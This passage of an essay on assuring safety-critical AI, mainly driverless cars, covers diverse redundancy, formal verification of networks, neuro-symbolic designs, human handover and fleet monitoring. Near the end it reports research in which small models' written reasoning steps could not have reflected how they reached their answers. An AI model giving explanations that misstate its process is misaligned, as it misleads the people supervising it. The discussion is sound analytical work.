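Identical copies of software share every design fault, so the usual defence is to build the second system differently, as *GURU* notes for nuclear plants. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that learned components often have correlated faults as well. Two networks from different companies may have trained on similar pictures and missed the same rare cases.

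Bloomfield and Rushby describe an accident in San Francisco in which a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under a driverless Cruise taxi, which dragged her for several yards. They doubt that any test set would have included this. Some situations are also so hard to interpret that every system may fail together. Nobody can test whether systems fail independently to the required level, since that would again take far too many hours.

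They still think different systems are useful together, as long as nobody multiplies their failure rates. Nuclear plants usually have an operating system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system. The safety case rests on the shutdown system. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

### Proving things about a network

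Formal verification replaces sampling with a proof that covers every input in some range. Suppose that a small network turns a sensor reading $x$ between −1 and 1 into a steering correction:

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

The engineers want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The quick method works out a range for each unit separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the method can only show that $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide because it includes cases where both units are active, which can't happen. If the engineers analyse negative and positive readings separately, one unit is always zero in each half, and the method shows that $y$ never exceeds 1. That proves the property for infinitely many readings, which testing can't do.

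The difficulty is the number of cases. A network with 300 such units has up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations of active and inactive units. Good tools eliminate most of them by calculating tighter ranges, but the work still grows quickly. Bensalem and colleagues wrote in 2023 that existing methods could handle only a limited number of units or varying inputs.

Tools have improved since then, partly through an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest one, in which each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, because a false proof of safety is much worse than no proof. The winning tool combined calculated ranges with splitting, as in the example above. Kaulen and colleagues still call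 the verification of neural networks "an open problem."

A second difficulty is stating what to prove, and larger computers can't solve it. Engineers can write down a limit on a steering correction, but nobody has a formula for which pictures contain a pedestrian. Researchers therefore often prove robustness instead, which means that small changes to a particular picture won't change its label. Bloomfield and Rushby object that robustness isn't what a car needs most, because a network could robustly label a pedestrian as a shadow.

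Formal verification suits small networks with a few well-defined inputs, such as a controller that receives speed and distance. It can't yet prove that a car's vision system correctly identifies what is in front of the car.

### Combining learning with explicit rules

Neuro-symbolic systems combine a learned part, which usually interprets sensor data or language, with a symbolic part that applies explicit rules. Carchidi (2026) argues that critical work needs both, because learned models are flexible but unreliable, while symbolic systems are reliable within a narrow field. His report for the New Lines Institute, an American think tank, *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, recommends that the US government spend $1.5 billion on neuro-symbolic systems over five years.

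Carchidi's clearest example is Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a program plans how to stack blocks. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the standard problems but only 23.6% of those that needed at least 20 steps. A conventional planning program, Fast Downward, solved all of them in a fraction of the time. Current language models would probably do much better, but Carchidi's main point, that a higher score is not a guarantee, would still apply to them. The comparison favours the planner, though, because someone must first describe the blocks to it in a formal language.

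Carchidi takes no stance on whether a safe system is "intelligent" or can "reason," and thinks these words only distract from the work. He cites Cummings with approval but differs from her on this point. She argues that generative AI is unsuitable for critical systems because it lacks higher reasoning, while he needs only the observation that it gives inaccurate and inconsistent answers.

The National Academies, whose report Carchidi relies on heavily, agree that learning alone won't close the gap. But they are less hopeful about neuro-symbolic designs, which they say do best in simulation and generalize poorly, arguably because the perceiving and reasoning parts are only loosely connected. They put more emphasis on designing for uncertainty, such as having a car slow down and leave more room when its perception is uncertain. They also want manufacturers to demonstrate safety before a product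 is widely used, rather than leaving investigators to find problems after accidents.

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that combining learned and symbolic AI solves the problems of either. The learned half remains opaque, and the symbolic half has the same weakness as the expert systems of the 1980s, in which individually sensible rules could contradict each other. Waymo's school bus failures were similar. A car should avoid blocking a bus, and it should stay stopped while children get off, but the software also needed to prioritize one rule over the other.

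Unlike the advocates of guards, Carchidi argues that engineers lose most of the benefit of a learned component if they isolate it so completely that its errors can't matter. That would be true if the guard were usually in control, but in the braking example the learned controller drives almost all the time, and the guard acts only when the car gets too close to something. His objection is stronger for perception, where no simple device can check the learned component's answer.

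### Handing over to a person

A system can also pass difficult cases to a person, if there is time. A radiologist can take a second look at an X-ray that a model has flagged, but Rueß and Burton point out that emergency braking has to work faster than any person could. If a motorway driver needs eight seconds to understand the situation and take over, a car at 100 km/h travels about 220 metres in that time.

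Bainbridge argued that people who have only been watching a system make poor backups, even when they have enough time to take over. The National Academies also note that many safety-critical sectors expect a system to comply without human intervention, so a plan to call for help does little to meet that expectation.

### Who does the adapting?

These methods mostly move human-like adaptation from the machine to people. Designers have to imagine what could go wrong, choose the operating limits and decide what counts as a safe response. For example, someone who sets a braking limit for dry roads has to realize that it might rain. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that even the best methods for finding hazards are imperfect and depend on skill and experience.

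After approval, other people watch for signs that the designers were wrong. Engineers might claim that a car stays at least a metre away from pedestrians, then record every time it doesn't. A rise in these cases can reveal a dirty sensor in one car or a mistaken assumption about the whole fleet before anyone gets hurt. Airlines have similarly reported incidents for decades. Investigators study them, and the regulator orders corrections or grounds the fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the repairs are imperfect.

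How well this works depends on the domain.

| | Railway signalling | City streets |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enter | Mostly trains that the operator has admitted | Anyone |
| What the system must detect | Whether a section is occupied | Many kinds of objects, and what people intend to do |
| Safe response to doubt | Stop the trains | Often stop, but a stopped car can block an ambulance or wait in the path of a truck |
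| Who handles surprises | Signallers and drivers, while the trains stand still | The car itself, at least for the first few seconds |

Unexpected problems also occur on railways. Rust or crushed leaves on the rails can insulate a train's wheels, so that the current keeps flowing and the section appears empty. The equipment can't detect this error. Railway staff learned about the problem, cleaned the rails and changed the equipment. If a signal fails at red, a signaller can authorize the driver to pass it slowly. People on a railway therefore adapt a lot, but they can usually do so while the trains wait.

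City streets allow this less often. Rueß and Burton argue that traditional safety engineering depends on a human fallback, predictable behaviour and a well-defined setting, and that AI systems in open environments weaken all three. Designers can respond to last week's events, for instance by keeping cars off roads that may flood, but not to something that happens in the next two seconds, unless a simple action such as braking is enough. The case for a machine that can itself adapt is therefore strongest where surprises are common, time is short and no single response is safe. Much of city driving doesn't meet all three conditions, which may be why Waymo's approach works as well as it does.

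### Would a human-like machine be easier to assure?

Engineers might find a machine's failures easier to anticipate if it failed as people do. Driving instructors, for example, know which mistakes beginners make and can watch for them. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that engineers can often foresee the hazards of an AI system by asking how an incompetent or malicious person would behave in the same role. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Within a day, hostile users had taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down. Engineers could have predicted this by imagining a naive new employee in the same position.

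They also see a practical use for human-like perception. One theory of the brain, called predictive processing, explains top-down reasoning as prediction. People use what they already believe to predict what they will see, and pay attention when the prediction fails. If a truck ahead suddenly disappeared from view, a car that worked this way would detect the failed prediction and look for a cause, such as a white truck that has moved in between and is hard to see against the clouds. It could then change lanes as a precaution. Engineers could also use the size of the car's prediction errors to measure how well it currently understands the road.

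Bloomfield and Rushby, who are mainly concerned with assurance, are arguing here for one part of the mechanism reading. But they claim only modest confidence in such a system and would still put a conventional emergency guard behind it.

Expectations can also delay a correct response. Suppose that a car expects a pedestrian in its lane in one moment out of 1,000. Its camera detects 95% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm 1% of the time. After one detection, the probability that someone is really there is

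$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 9\%$$

A second, independent detection raises the probability of a pedestrian to 90%. On a motorway, where the car puts the chance of a pedestrian at any moment at one in a million, it takes four such detections to exceed 50%. Ignoring a single faint signal prevents a lot of pointless braking. But successive pictures from one camera are far from independent, so a car that reasons correctly would need even more of them. The crew of Air France 447 may have made a similar mistake when they failed to act on the stall warning. A simple guard doesn't weigh a detection against prior expectations, which is a good reason to keep one even in a machine that perceives as people do.

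A machine that explained itself as a colleague does would also be easier to check, but only if its explanations reflected how it reached its answers. Carchidi describes an experiment in which researchers trained three small language models to find paths through a grid, using the written steps of a path-finding program. The model that did best had learned from steps the researchers had deliberately corrupted, so its own written steps couldn't have been a sound account of how it found the path. The result doesn't show that all written reasoning is unreliable, because these were small models on an artificial task, but it does show that a model's good answers aren't evidence that its explanations are good.

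Carchidi compares such explanations to a robot's human shape, which leads people to expect human abilities. A machine that seems human in some ways may therefore be more dangerous to supervise than one that is obviously a machine, because people will rely on a superficial resemblance.

Engineers could measure predictability directly by showing supervisors a set of cases, asking where the machine will fail, and comparing the answers with what it does. A human-like machine might do well on this test if it also made human-like mistakes, which current vision models don't. A railway signal would also do well, because a new signaller can learn the main ways it fails from a short list.
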